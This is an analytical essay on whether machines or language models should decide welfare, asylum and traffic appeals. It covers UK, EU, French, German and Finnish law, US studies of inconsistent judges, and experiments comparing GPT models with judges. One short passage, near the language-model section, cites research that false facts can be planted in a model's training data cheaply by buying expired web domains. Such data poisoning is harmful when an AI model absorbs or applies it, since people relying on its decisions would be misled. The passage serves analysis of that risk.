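British data protection law therefore roughly matches the stakes-based split, though it wasn't designed to. Nearly every PIP appeal depends on health data, and most asylum appeals involve politics, religion, ethnicity or sexuality, while a parking appeal may need only a photograph and a payment record. But a driver who says his passenger had fallen ill brings health data into a £70 dispute. A claimant who says the DWP added up her wages wrongly may face a debt of thousands of pounds and still fall outside the stricter rule.

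Parliament can authorise machines to make decisions even where the data are sensitive, and it may already have partly done so for benefits. The Social Security Act 1998 allows the DWP's decisions to be made "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". This wording seems to cover mandatory reconsideration, because the DWP is then revising its own decision. The government would still have to show that the 1998 power meets the new Act's conditions for sensitive data.

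The 1998 Act does not extend to the tribunal. Under the Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007, the First-tier Tribunal consists of judges and other members, and the state appoints people with suitable qualifications or experience. This appointment rule excludes machines, but Parliament did not write it to protect appellants from artificial intelligence and could change it with another Act.

Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as "meaningful human involvement" in a decision. The same government defends the DWP's refusals on appeal, so one side in these disputes can influence what the safeguard means.

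### What the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk AI includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It also includes systems that help authorities examine asylum applications and "associated complaints", including by assessing the reliability of evidence. A separate entry covers AI that helps judges research the facts and the law and apply the law to the facts. Vos would be surprised if this entry covered a system that advises a judge but not one that makes the decision, although he wonders whether the definition is too broad.

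The entry for courts doesn't mention the sum in dispute, so it would apply to a tool that helps a Dutch judge assess a speeding fine as well as to one that helps with an asylum appeal. But the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. It also excludes simple programs that follow rules written entirely by people, so a conventional benefits calculator that wrongly refuses a family may fall outside the Act altogether.

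Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The article does not require a person to decide each case, so a supervisor who monitors thousands of benefit decisions and can switch off the system might be enough.

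Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their face or another physical feature. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can drop this requirement in asylum and migration cases if it is disproportionate under the law.

The clearest support for human judges is an introductory recital to the Act, which says that final judicial decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret the Act but do not create a separate prohibition. This one also concerns only courts, so it is little help to a claimant whose appeal is still with the authority that refused her.

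For the uses described here, these duties don't apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a July 2026 law postponed them.

### Can a machine be a tribunal?

Data protection law and the AI Act mostly regulate how organisations use machines, while Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights governs who may judge. The Convention binds Britain as well as the EU's members. Article 6 entitles people to a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" when a decision determines their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. If a machine cannot be such a tribunal, a government that lets one make the final decision on these matters breaches the Convention.

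Vos thinks a machine probably cannot be "independent and impartial". He argues that its programming and training dictate its answers, so it can only imitate independence. He acknowledges that judges are also shaped by their upbringing and education, but thinks the phrase already allows for that when applied to people. He thinks the crucial difference is that a machine has no emotions and cannot feel empathy. He holds this position tentatively and says he can see both sides.

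Empathy is a strange basis for the conclusion. The European Court of Human Rights judges a tribunal's independence by who appoints its members, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure and whether they appear independent. It judges impartiality by whether a judge is biased and whether the circumstances give people good reason to fear bias. Neither test requires empathy, which can bias a judge.

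A supporter of machine judges could adapt these tests fairly easily. A model that the DWP controls would fail them in a benefit appeal, but it is less clear whether a model that the judiciary controls and tests openly would fail.

*Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020) gives Vos a better argument. The Strasbourg court said that a tribunal, by its very nature, consists of judges selected on merit, with both technical competence and moral integrity. A machine may be competent, but it is hard to see what moral integrity would mean in something that cannot be tempted or ashamed. But the case concerned a minister who had broken the rules when appointing human judges, so the court had no reason to consider machines. The court also treats the Convention as a "living instrument" whose meaning can develop, and it has not yet decided whether a machine can be a tribunal.

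Vos also raises the possibility that, if a machine is not a tribunal, a judge breaches Article 6 whenever machine learning informs the judgment. He suggests that states might then have to soften the article. Softening it seems unnecessary. Interpreters and medical experts regularly inform judgments without being tribunals, and this is acceptable because the judge still decides.

Even if Vos is right about machines, Article 6 protects the appellants in almost the reverse order from the proposal. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), a driver was fined 60 marks for hitting a parked car. Germany called this a regulatory offence rather than a crime, but the Strasbourg court held that Article 6's protections for criminal cases still applied, so they also cover an ordinary speeding fine. The court has also applied Article 6 to disputes over many welfare benefits. But in *Maaouia v. France* (2000), it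 held that the article does not apply to decisions about whether a foreigner may enter, stay or be deported, so someone appealing against a refusal of asylum cannot rely on it.

If an asylum appellant may face torture, Articles 3 and 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights together entitle him to an effective remedy, which the Strasbourg court says must involve "independent and rigorous scrutiny" of his claim. But the authority providing it doesn't have to be a court. Inside the EU, Article 47 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles asylum appellants to an independent and impartial tribunal, so the argument about machine judges matters more to an appellant in France than to one in Britain.

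Article 6 also leaves room for machines at earlier stages. *Öztürk* allows officials to impose minor penalties on drivers, provided they can then take the whole matter to a proper tribunal. The same reasoning would allow a machine to make the first decision, or perhaps to decide an internal review, if a human tribunal could reconsider both the facts and the law.

The court sometimes accepts less than that in welfare cases. In *Ali v. the United Kingdom* (2015), a homeless woman had refused an offer of housing and said she never received the council's letter warning her of the consequences. A council officer did not believe her, and the judge who heard her appeal could consider only points of law. The Strasbourg court accepted this, partly because she could make her case to a senior officer who had taken no part in the original decision. A government could cite *Ali* to defend a machine whose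 findings of fact nobody re-examines. Opponents would reply that the arrangement was fair partly because the officer was senior and could be persuaded.

Britain's courts can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but they cannot strike it down. An Act that clearly appointed a machine as a tribunal would therefore remain in force until Parliament changed it.

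The treaty right to social security is no more specific about who decides. Langford (2020), in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, notes that the UN committee responsible for it treats access to a "system" that covers people against set risks as the right's first element, and that Norway was already calculating housing benefits automatically in 1972. In his view, human rights lawyers should weigh the failures of machines against the bias, laziness and error of officials, and try to reduce the danger from both. That is a reasonable way to choose between two benefit systems, but it treats a fair hearing mainly as a means of avoiding errors, whereas Article 6 entitles people to a tribunal even if the decision they contest was correct.

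### Lines that ignore the stakes

Some countries require a human for certain decisions only, which is more practical than a general right to a human or no right at all. In France the requirement depends on the stage of the case, while in Germany and Finland it depends on how much judgment the decision requires. Finnish Customs also considers the outcome. Unlike Canada's impact levels, these rules do not depend on how much harm a decision could do.

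| Line | Rule | Reason for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | A machine may make the first decision, but a person must decide the appeal | Anyone who objects gets a person's attention | Does nothing for people who never appeal, and uses officials' time on trivial appeals |
| Discretion | A machine may decide only when the rules settle the answer | Nobody can write out in advance a judgment that the law leaves open | Lets a machine decide very serious cases if the rules are clear |
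| Outcome | A machine may accept a request, but only a person may refuse it | Someone who gets what she asked for needs no protection | Nobody may notice wrongful acceptances |

#### By stage in France

French law comes closest to requiring that every appeal involve a person. A 2018 reform of its data protection act lets public authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone, but forbids them to decide an administrative appeal solely by automated processing of personal data. The provision is now in Article 47 of the act.

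More than sixty senators challenged the reform before it took effect. They argued that officials would give up their power to assess people's individual situations, and that nobody could know the rules applied by an algorithm that rewrites itself. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, rejected the challenge in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), largely because of the safeguards. The authority must state that an algorithm made the decision and explain its main features on request. It may not rely on the algorithm alone if the explanation would reveal protected secrets, or if the algorithm uses sensitive data such as health or political opinions. Someone who loses the administrative appeal can still go to court, where the judge can demand details of the algorithm.

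The Conseil constitutionnel also barred authorities from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. A language model that is no longer being trained might be allowed under that rule. The authority would have more trouble meeting its duty to explain to the person, in detail and in terms she can understand, how the algorithm treated her case. It cannot meet that duty by giving her the model's written reasons if those reasons are not what produced the answer.

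An amendment published by the Sénat (2022) would have combined the ban on automated appeals with a stricter test for first decisions. An algorithm could have decided alone only if it strictly applied the law to facts whose truth and legal meaning someone had established without it. The final law left that test out, so a French authority may let an algorithm assess a person's situation by criteria set in advance, as long as a person handles any complaint.

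The ban covers appeals to the administration itself. People refused asylum in France appeal to a specialised court, where the ban doesn't directly apply and other rules provide for human judges. But a driver who disputes a French municipal parking charge must normally appeal first to the authority that issued it. On the wording of the law, a machine may not decide that appeal alone, even though it is one of those that supporters of splitting appeals by stakes most want to automate.

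The stage of the case matters to an appellant, because she has objected and usually has something to say that the first decision missed. But many people may never contest a wrong decision, and neither the French rule nor the proposal to reserve welfare appeals for human decision-makers helps them.

#### By discretion in Germany and Finland

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither *Ermessen* nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is the freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. A *Beurteilungsspielraum* is a margin for deciding whether a condition is met, and courts largely leave such decisions to the authority, as they do with an examiner's view of how good an essay is.

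Ludwigs and Velling date section 35a to 1 January 2017. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), a July law to reduce bureaucracy, amends several other parts of the same act but not section 35a.

The strict test does not cover German social benefits. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, explains that tax and social law allow a machine to decide whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority itself chooses whether to automate. Social law requires it to consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the automated process would miss, which should help someone with an unusual problem if she knows what to report. Even so, people applying for benefits in Germany have less protection from full automation than people applying for an ordinary business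 licence. Lawmakers considered benefits especially suitable for automation because officials decide so many claims under detailed rules, which is also the reason others give for automating parking tickets.

Asylum shows a deeper problem with a test based on discretion, which can easily overlook cases where the law is strict but the facts are in doubt. German officials must recognise anyone who meets the legal definition of a refugee, and a court can fully review whether someone does. The decision therefore involves neither of the two kinds of freedom that section 35a protects from automation, even though it may depend entirely on whether somebody believes the applicant's account of torture. The main obstacle to using a machine is that a separate law would have to permit it.

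Finland's test is broader. According to Traficom, a machine may decide only if nothing in the case information or the grounds for the decision needs individual examination. That should exclude an appeal about whether someone is telling the truth. Hirvonen (2023) notes that the bill behind the reform covered only "rule-based" automation, and both Traficom and Finnish Customs confirm that they don't use learning AI for automated decisions. Conticelli found that lawyers in most countries worry about full automation rather than the type of algorithm. France and Finland are right to consider both, since a tribunal can inspect a written rule more easily than a prediction.

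A Finnish official can also make the judgments a case requires and then let the machine finish it. If software only prepares a draft for an officer to handle, the PRH, Finland's patent and registration office, does not treat the result as an automated decision. What the officer does with the draft may therefore matter more in practice than whether the case needs individual judgment.

The test allows machines to make some important decisions. The Finnish Immigration Service's *Automated decision* lists citizenship and first residence permits for students among the applications that the agency's system may decide automatically in specific cases. The system decides applications that meet the requirements and passes incomplete or unclear ones to a specialist. Asylum is not on the list. A citizenship decision matters far more to most people than a parking fine, but it can be easy to make when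 the case is clear.

Someone has to judge beforehand which cases are clear, and in Finland the authority itself does this. So that its judgment can be challenged, the authority must publish a decision stating why it is introducing the automated procedure, what the legal basis is and who approved it. An appellant can therefore find out who authorised the system, even though nobody considered her case individually.

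Lawmakers can also make more cases suitable for machines by writing laws that require no judgment. Langford reports that critics fear a rush to simplify law for this purpose. The effect on appellants depends on how lawmakers simplify it. A rule that admits every slightly late appeal and a rule that admits none are equally easy to automate, and both would satisfy the German test.

The GDPR leaves other countries room to allow automated decisions. Sweden has allowed automated administrative decisions since 2018, under a provision that does not limit them to decisions without discretion. An Austrian ministerial draft, summarised by the Austrian Parliament (2026) in March, would create a legal basis for fully automated written decisions.

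#### By outcome at Finnish Customs

Finnish Customs issued about 3.76 million decisions in 2022 and automated 96% of them. As a rule, it may automate only decisions in the customer's favour. If Customs does not accept a declaration, an official hears the customer and issues the decision. Customs does not use automation to impose sanctions.

Since January 2024, the same approach has applied to requests for an administrative review, in which a customer challenges a decision and presents a new claim or new evidence. A machine may accept the request, but an official must issue any decision that refuses it or differs from what the customer asked for. The earlier arguments about dignity and the rights of a late appellant both supported a rule like this, because a person should have to defend a refusal. Finland has shown that a state can put such a rule into law, though it did so for import disputes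 rather than asylum or welfare claims.

Finnish authorities do not all automate reviews to the same extent. Traficom never processes requests for review automatically, even to accept them. A person therefore handles every driver's request, but even drivers with an obviously good case have to wait for that person.

Customs explains its approach by saying that a customer whose claim succeeds doesn't need the protection of a human decision. That holds only if nobody else loses, so Customs does not let a machine decide cases that concern other parties. Wrongly accepting a claim can also cost the taxpayer money, and the customer who benefits is unlikely to report the mistake. To catch such mistakes, Customs sends some cases to officials, either at random or because the cases carry particular risks.

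The rule about refusals has exceptions. A machine may reject a request to cancel an import declaration before clearance, and may close a case when the customer misses a deadline and does nothing. In customs the loss is often small, because the customer can submit a new declaration. In a benefit appeal, the deadline exception would let a machine close the file of a claimant who was too ill to answer a letter. She would lose her money without anyone formally refusing her, so a welfare version of the rule would have to involve a person when a claimant doesn't reply.

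### A speeding fine, an overpayment and an asylum refusal

Suppose a country applied each line to all its appeals, instead of having separate procedures for traffic offences and asylum as most countries do. One appellant disputes a speeding fine. A second is appealing against a demand from the benefits office for £1,200 that it says it overpaid her. A third is appealing against a refusal of asylum.

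| Rule | Speeding fine | Benefit overpayment | Asylum refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes-based split | Machine | Person | Person |
| Stage | Person | Person | Person |
| Discretion | Machine for the camera reading, person for a plea of emergency | Machine for the sum, person for a request to waive the debt | Person under a test as broad as Finland's, unclear under Germany's |
| Outcome | Machine may cancel it, person must uphold it | Machine may cancel it, person must uphold or reduce it | Machine may grant asylum, person must refuse it |

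Drawing the line by stage differs from dividing cases by their stakes only for the speeding fine. Having a person review these appeals is expensive because there are so many of them, and the reviewer must check a camera reading even though the driver may have disputed it only to delay payment. But the driver whose passenger had collapsed can have a person consider his case without first persuading anyone that it is unusual.

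If discretion determines which questions need a person, each type of appeal will contain some questions that do and some that don't. If the claimant says the office counted the same payslip twice, a machine can correct the sum as well as a person can. If she says she spent the money in good faith on her child's winter clothes and cannot repay it, a person has to decide whether the law lets the office waive the debt and whether it should. Dividing appeals by stakes instead would give her a person for both questions, but would give the driver none for his plea of emergency.

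Many appeals mix the two kinds of question, and people without a lawyer may not know which they are raising. The claimant might write only that the debt is "unfair". A program could treat this as a challenge to the amount, find the arithmetic correct and close the case. Dividing appeals by whether they involve discretion is safe for people like her only if the system passes unclear appeals to an official.

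Letting machines accept appeals but not refuse them saves the least work in low-stakes cases, where dividing appeals by stakes saves the most. If a machine could accept 2,000 of 10,000 speeding appeals because the camera was faulty or the car had been sold, officials would still have to decide the other 8,000, including many that no sensible person would accept. Under the stakes-based split, a machine would refuse those hopeless appeals in seconds.

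For the overpayment and the asylum claim, though, drawing the line by outcome lets a machine do more than the split does. If the office's own records show that the claimant reported her wages on time and was never overpaid, a machine could cancel the debt the same day. Under the split, she would have to wait for a person to confirm that she owes nothing.

Asylum is harder than customs because a favourable decision is harder to check. Customs can compare a declaration with an invoice, but an appellant who fled his country may have no documents. If a machine granted asylum to anyone whose story resembled those of successful appellants, people would learn which story to tell. A government could limit automatic grants to cases that reliable evidence already settles, for example when it accepts that the appellant belongs to a group it always protects. A judge would decide all other appeals, and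 would have to know that the machine's failure to grant asylum was not evidence against the appellant.

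## Do human adjudicators decide these cases better than machines would?

A rule that only a person may refuse an appeal helps appellants if people are reasonably good at telling strong cases from weak ones. Most of the evidence on this comes from the United States, where agencies have released records linking each decision to the official who made it.

### Two judges in one building

In the early 2000s, a Colombian seeking asylum in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, found this gap in 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges, and similar gaps among the asylum officers who hear many claims first. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%.

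A clerk assigns cases to the judges of a court at random. A judge may get a run of weak claims, but over a large number of cases every judge should see much the same mix of strong and weak ones. The gap between 5% and 88% must therefore come almost entirely from differences between the judges.

The study also found that women judges granted asylum more often than men. Because cases were assigned at random, the reason has to lie with the judges, perhaps in their earlier careers, which also made a difference. Applicants with good lawyers won more often too, but lawyers choose their clients, so some of those applicants may have had better claims to begin with.

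Judges in the same city still differ widely in how often they grant asylum. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a nonpartisan group that analyses government data, gives individual judges' grant rates over six years. They ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These rates combine applicants of every nationality, so differences between cases may explain more of the gap than they did in Miami.

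Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, note that results in American disability claims also differ markedly from one official to another. One notorious example is David Daugherty, a judge in West Virginia who awarded benefits in all but four of the 1,284 cases he decided in the 2010 fiscal year. He later admitted taking money from a lawyer whose clients he approved, and he had bypassed random assignment to take that lawyer's cases himself. An approval rate like his could also come from generosity or an unusual caseload, so the rate alone doesn't show the cause.

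Efforts to make judges decide more consistently can do harm. In *Refugee Roulette in an administrative law context*, Taylor compares asylum with disability claims, where she finds an "unhappy history" of attempted reform. In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration reviewed the decisions of judges who approved the most claims. A federal court criticised the programme in 1984 for pressuring judges to refuse claims. Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors recommend better training and stronger, more independent appeals rather than quotas.

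### How one decision sways the next

Individual judges can also be inconsistent. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) examined 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 American judges to test whether granting one claim affected the next decision. It shouldn't, because judges are randomly assigned cases and take them in the order they were filed. The researchers also controlled for how often other judges in the same court had recently granted asylum, in case many strong claims had arrived together.

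Across all the decisions, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had just granted it to someone else. The effect was larger among judges who neither granted nor refused nearly every claim, and it rose to 3.3 points when these judges heard two cases of the same type on one day. After two grants in a row, they were 5.5 points less likely to grant the next claim than after two refusals, a substantial drop when the average grant rate is 29%.

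The most likely explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that random outcomes even out over a short run. A judge who has just heard two good claims is inclined to expect a bad one. Chen and his co-authors could not rule out a related explanation, that an ordinary claim looks weaker after a very strong one. Self-imposed quotas fit the data less well, because the order of recent decisions mattered even when the number of grants was the same.

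In the group where the effect was strongest, about 1.6% of decisions would have gone the other way without it. That is small compared with the gap in Miami, but nobody can defend it as a reasonable difference of opinion about the law. A program can avoid this mistake because it can read each file without any record of the one before.

People can also reduce the effect. It was weaker among experienced judges. In a separate experiment with Indian loan officers, it shrank when the officers earned more for accurate decisions and when they spent longer on a file.

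### What disagreement proves

If one judge grants 5 of every 100 similar claims and another grants 88, they must reach different results in at least 83 of them. If every claim has one right answer, one judge is wrong each time they differ. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 83% and average at least 41.5%.

The arithmetic doesn't show which judge made the errors. If 88 of the 100 applicants were refugees, the generous judge might have decided every case correctly. American law also lets a judge refuse asylum to some people who qualify for it, so both decisions may have been acceptable in a few of the disagreements, but it is hard to believe that they were in 83.

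Agreement between judges proves even less about whether they decide correctly. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges granted asylum in only 5.5% of the cases they decided in June 2026. Two judges who each grant about 6 of the same 100 claims can disagree about at most 12, so the courts may now be far more consistent than Miami was. But the grant rate had been above 50% earlier in Joe Biden's presidency, and although the mix of applicants changes, the share who are genuine refugees is unlikely to have fallen by nine-tenths in a few years.

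Part of the change came from replacing judges. Of the 735 immigration judges serving in late 2024, 279 resigned or lost their jobs over the next two fiscal years. But many who stayed also began refusing more claims. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the period from 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them refused a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. Comparing judges who are randomly assigned cases cannot reveal a shift like this, because it measures how they differ from one another, not how far they are from the right answer.

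### Who would clear Britain's queue?

The American record may be a poor guide to how British judges respond to political pressure, because American immigration judges work for the Department of Justice, while British tribunal judges are independent of the Home Office. Britain's more visible problem is delay. Eastern Eye reported an asylum appeal backlog of 104,400, nearly double the figure a year earlier, and ministers now put it above 120,000.

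Delay can make decisions worse. An appellant who waits a year may forget dates or lose touch with a witness, and a judge may then treat a gap in his story as a sign that he is lying. The tribunal also has to assess the danger he would face now, so evidence about his country may need updating before the hearing.

The government plans to have more people decide appeals. Nation.Cymru's *Public to decide asylum cases as Mahmood pledges to speed up decisions* reports that a new appeals body is due to start work in late 2027 with adjudicators "from a range of backgrounds". Officials hope that wider eligibility will greatly increase the number of appeals the body can hear. It would give priority to cases in the public interest and to offenders who have done serious harm.

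Hiring more adjudicators could plausibly clear the queue. The American judges in the gambler's fallacy study handled about two asylum cases a day. At that rate, one person working 220 days a year would decide 440 appeals, so about 270 additional adjudicators could decide 120,000 in a year if no new appeals arrived. The true number would be higher because new appeals do arrive and hearings need interpreters and rooms, but a government that wanted to hire enough people probably could.

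Their inexperience may be a problem. Chen and his co-authors found that judges with less than eight years on the bench were more easily swayed by their previous decision, and everyone on a newly recruited panel starts with none. Mahmood's comparison with magistrates is also less reassuring than it sounds, because magistrates in England usually hear contested cases in twos or threes, with a legal adviser in the room, so someone else may notice one person's lapse.

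Legal training doesn't guarantee good decisions either. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* notes that American immigration judges must be lawyers, but that the attorney general appoints them and the president has removed some who often granted asylum. Bloomberg Law, citing people familiar with the training, reported that officials told new judges to grant asylum only in rare circumstances and advised them to refuse it without hearings (summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2026). The new judges had only a few weeks of training. Performance rules now set a target of four to six cases a day for each judge, up from about three.

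These judges satisfy a rule that a person must decide. By itself, the rule guarantees neither expertise nor independence.

### Language models as judges

Researchers have begun to give language models the same cases as human judges. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, which differed in whether they described the defendant sympathetically and whether the decision under appeal followed precedent.

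The human judges responded to the sympathetic details and ignored the precedent, the opposite of what a judge who simply applied the law would do. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and sympathetic details did not. Students in the same experiment had decided the same way. Posner and Saran tried different instructions to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

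They call GPT-4o a "formalist", meaning that it applied legal rules without regard to who would benefit. Most people would not want the students as judges, so resembling them does not count in GPT-4o's favour. But there are obvious reasons to want a decision-maker who follows precedent regardless of how likeable the parties are. The finding about human judges is also less certain than the contrast suggests, because the 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, with about eight for each.

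A second experiment by the same pair, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a civil dispute over a car accident. GPT-5 reached the result that the researchers counted as legally correct every time, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the same case did so 52% of the time. Some versions of the case used a flexible legal standard instead of a firm rule, which makes a different answer less clearly a mistake.

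The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports from a later lecture that Posner himself doesn't expect models to replace judges soon. Others distrust models' appearance of objectivity. Coan and Surden (2025) connect the seeming neutrality of a model's legal analysis with the hope, dating back at least to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, of removing judges' subjectivity from the law. Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* criticises the related idea that a model can supply empirical evidence of what a legal text means.

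A model's consistent answers can hide the choices behind them, such as which texts its makers trained it on or how someone worded its instructions. At a panel that Harvard Law School reported on, one speaker cited research by Google staff which found that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains. A government that tortures its opponents would have a motive to plant false reassurances about its prisons.

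Neither experiment tested fact-finding, the main task of the First-tier Tribunal. The war crimes materials and the accident file gave the judges and the model the facts, whereas a tribunal has to work out what happened, often from the appellant's word alone. The evidence that models apply settled law well is therefore a weak basis for judging how well they would decide whom to believe, and comparable experiments on welfare and asylum appeals are hard to find.

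### Nobody can mark the answers

Agreement with judges' past decisions is a poor test of whether a machine decides cases well. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues predicted American asylum rulings with about 80% accuracy on the day a case opened, using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. Their program had no information about what had happened to the applicant, so this figure does not mean that it decided 80% of cases correctly. They presented the result as a worrying fact about the courts.

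A program that refused everyone would have matched 94% of the judges' decisions in June 2026. It would have matched far fewer a few years earlier, when judges granted about half of all claims, even though it would have treated each applicant the same way. Agreement with past decisions therefore measures how well a machine imitates the judges of a particular time. Coglianese and Lai, who favour automation, accept that a system may learn the biases in its data.

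Bail decisions are easier to check. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the authorities later find out whether he returned to court or committed another crime. They don't find out what a jailed defendant would have done, but if a court assigns cases at random, a lenient judge will have released many people like those a strict judge jailed. Researchers can then use the disagreement between judges to estimate what would happen under a different rule. Coglianese and Lai cite one such estimate that software could reduce jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime.

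The authorities seldom see how an asylum decision turns out, whether the person wins or loses. Someone who wins stays in Britain, so nobody learns what would have happened to him at home. Someone who loses may go into hiding or leave for another country. If Britain does remove him, officials rarely follow what happens next, and secret police would not disclose it if they tortured him.

Even perfect records of what happened to applicants would not show whether a single asylum decision was right, because the law protects people from risk. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the US Supreme Court indicated that a one-in-ten chance of persecution can be enough for asylum. If a court granted asylum to 100 people who each faced exactly that risk, about 90 of them would have come to no harm at home, but the decisions to protect them could still have been correct.

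Forecasters check estimates of risk by comparing many of them with what happened. They call a set of estimates well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, those given a 30% chance about 30% of the time, and so on. Checking an asylum model this way would require knowing what happened to large numbers of people after their return, including some whom the model had rated as in danger. A state cannot deliberately send such people back to collect that data.

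Accuracy is easier to test in PIP appeals than in asylum appeals, because an occupational therapist can watch whether someone can cook a meal unaided. The person's condition may have changed between the decision and the therapist's visit, but a tribunal could still compare judges and a model with evidence that neither had produced. It could also give several experienced panels the same file to decide independently, and test the model on the cases where they all agree. This second method would work for asylum too, but it would miss mistakes that experienced judges share.

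### A right to the better decision

If people are often inconsistent and machines can improve, a right to a human decision may entitle appellants to the worse decision-maker. Huq therefore proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than forecasters do, to cover due process, privacy and equality as well as accuracy. If a model made biased or badly founded decisions, the person affected could demand a better model, but not a human decision.

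His right applies only where machines are feasible, which he takes to mean that officials make many such decisions and there is enough historical data to predict them well. He thinks that excludes most civil and criminal trials but includes welfare decisions. Asylum decisions are also numerous, and there are plenty of past rulings, but there is no data on the danger people would have faced, which is what matters. Without that data, a court could hardly judge whether a model met his standard.

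Coglianese defends Huq's view in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He wants governments to compare a machine with the officials it would replace, rather than with an ideal judge, and to use whichever performs better after proper testing and audits. He thinks people may one day demand machine decisions as a moral or legal right. He agrees with Huq that some decisions, such as those about fundamental values, may not suit machines.

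Coglianese is right to compare human adjudicators with machines, but he sometimes treats evidence of human failings as if it were enough to settle the comparison. He and Lai write that the limitations of human decision-making "almost singlehandedly make the case" for AI in government. Fatigue, prejudice and the gambler's fallacy show that there is room for improvement, but not that a particular model would provide it. He and Lai recognise this when they tell administrators to ask whether a tool would outperform the existing process at a specific task.

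Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that when AI outperforms people, individuals should have a right to demand it, governments should have a duty to use it, and the law should sometimes forbid people to intervene. She finds it odd that legislators insist most strongly on human involvement when the stakes are highest, since mistakes then do the most harm. Her argument challenges the idea of dividing cases between people and machines by their stakes, which would leave asylum appeals to judges, even though one judge may grant 5% of claims and another 88%.

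Lobel calls for comparing people and machines on six points: current performance, capacity to handle more cases, how well outsiders can understand a decision, how easily they can trace a failure, prospects for improvement, and legal liability. A machine could plainly handle more asylum appeals than people can. Its failures might also be easier to trace if the tribunal kept a copy of the model and could rerun old cases.

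Lobel's best example comes from aviation. International rules require planes to use the autopilot where they fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation, because it holds height more precisely than a pilot does. Passengers accept this, so people evidently can trust a machine with their lives. But an altimeter shows immediately whether the autopilot is at the right height, and tribunals have no comparable way to check asylum decisions. Lobel's duty arises only when somebody has shown that the machine is better. For now, that could be shown for some benefit decisions, but for asylum it is hard even to say what would count as showing it.

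She treats the decision as a service that either a person or a machine could supply. Someone who thinks a person must be accountable for disbelieving an appellant can therefore accept all of these comparisons and still reject her conclusion.

### One error in every case

The strongest practical objection to a single model is that it would repeat its mistakes across all appeals. One appellant in Miami may draw a harsh judge, but the next may draw a generous one. If one model decides every appeal and has learned to rate people as less credible when they cannot remember dates, it will do so in every such case, including when trauma has damaged the person's memory.

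A small calculation shows that this can happen even when the model is more accurate than the judges. For any set of estimates, the average squared error divides into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the truth. Noise is the spread of the estimates around their average, measured by the standard deviation.

Suppose the law protects anyone who faces at least a 10% risk of persecution, and a certain group of applicants faces a 15% risk. Five judges estimate the risk at 2%, 4%, 6%, 12% and 16%. Their average is 8%, so the bias is 7 points and bias² is 49. Noise² is 27.2, so the average squared error is 76.2. A model trained to reproduce the judges' average always estimates 8%, so it has no noise and its squared error is 49.

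| Invented figures | Average squared error | Applicants who get the protection they are due |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five judges, assigned at random | 76.2 | 2 in 5 |
| One model that reproduces their average | 49 | None |

The model makes worse decisions than the judges here, even though its estimates are better. Two of the five judges make estimates that pass the 10% mark, so 40% of these refugees get asylum, while the model refuses the whole group. If the judges' average had been 11%, the model would have protected the whole group, and some of the judges would have refused. Removing the noise leaves the shared bias, so everyone's result depends on whether that bias puts the estimate above or below 10%.

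Disagreement between judges is also useful. When one judge grants a kind of claim that another refuses, lawyers notice, and a higher court may have to decide who is right. A single model that refused all such claims would produce no conflicting decisions to prompt that review.

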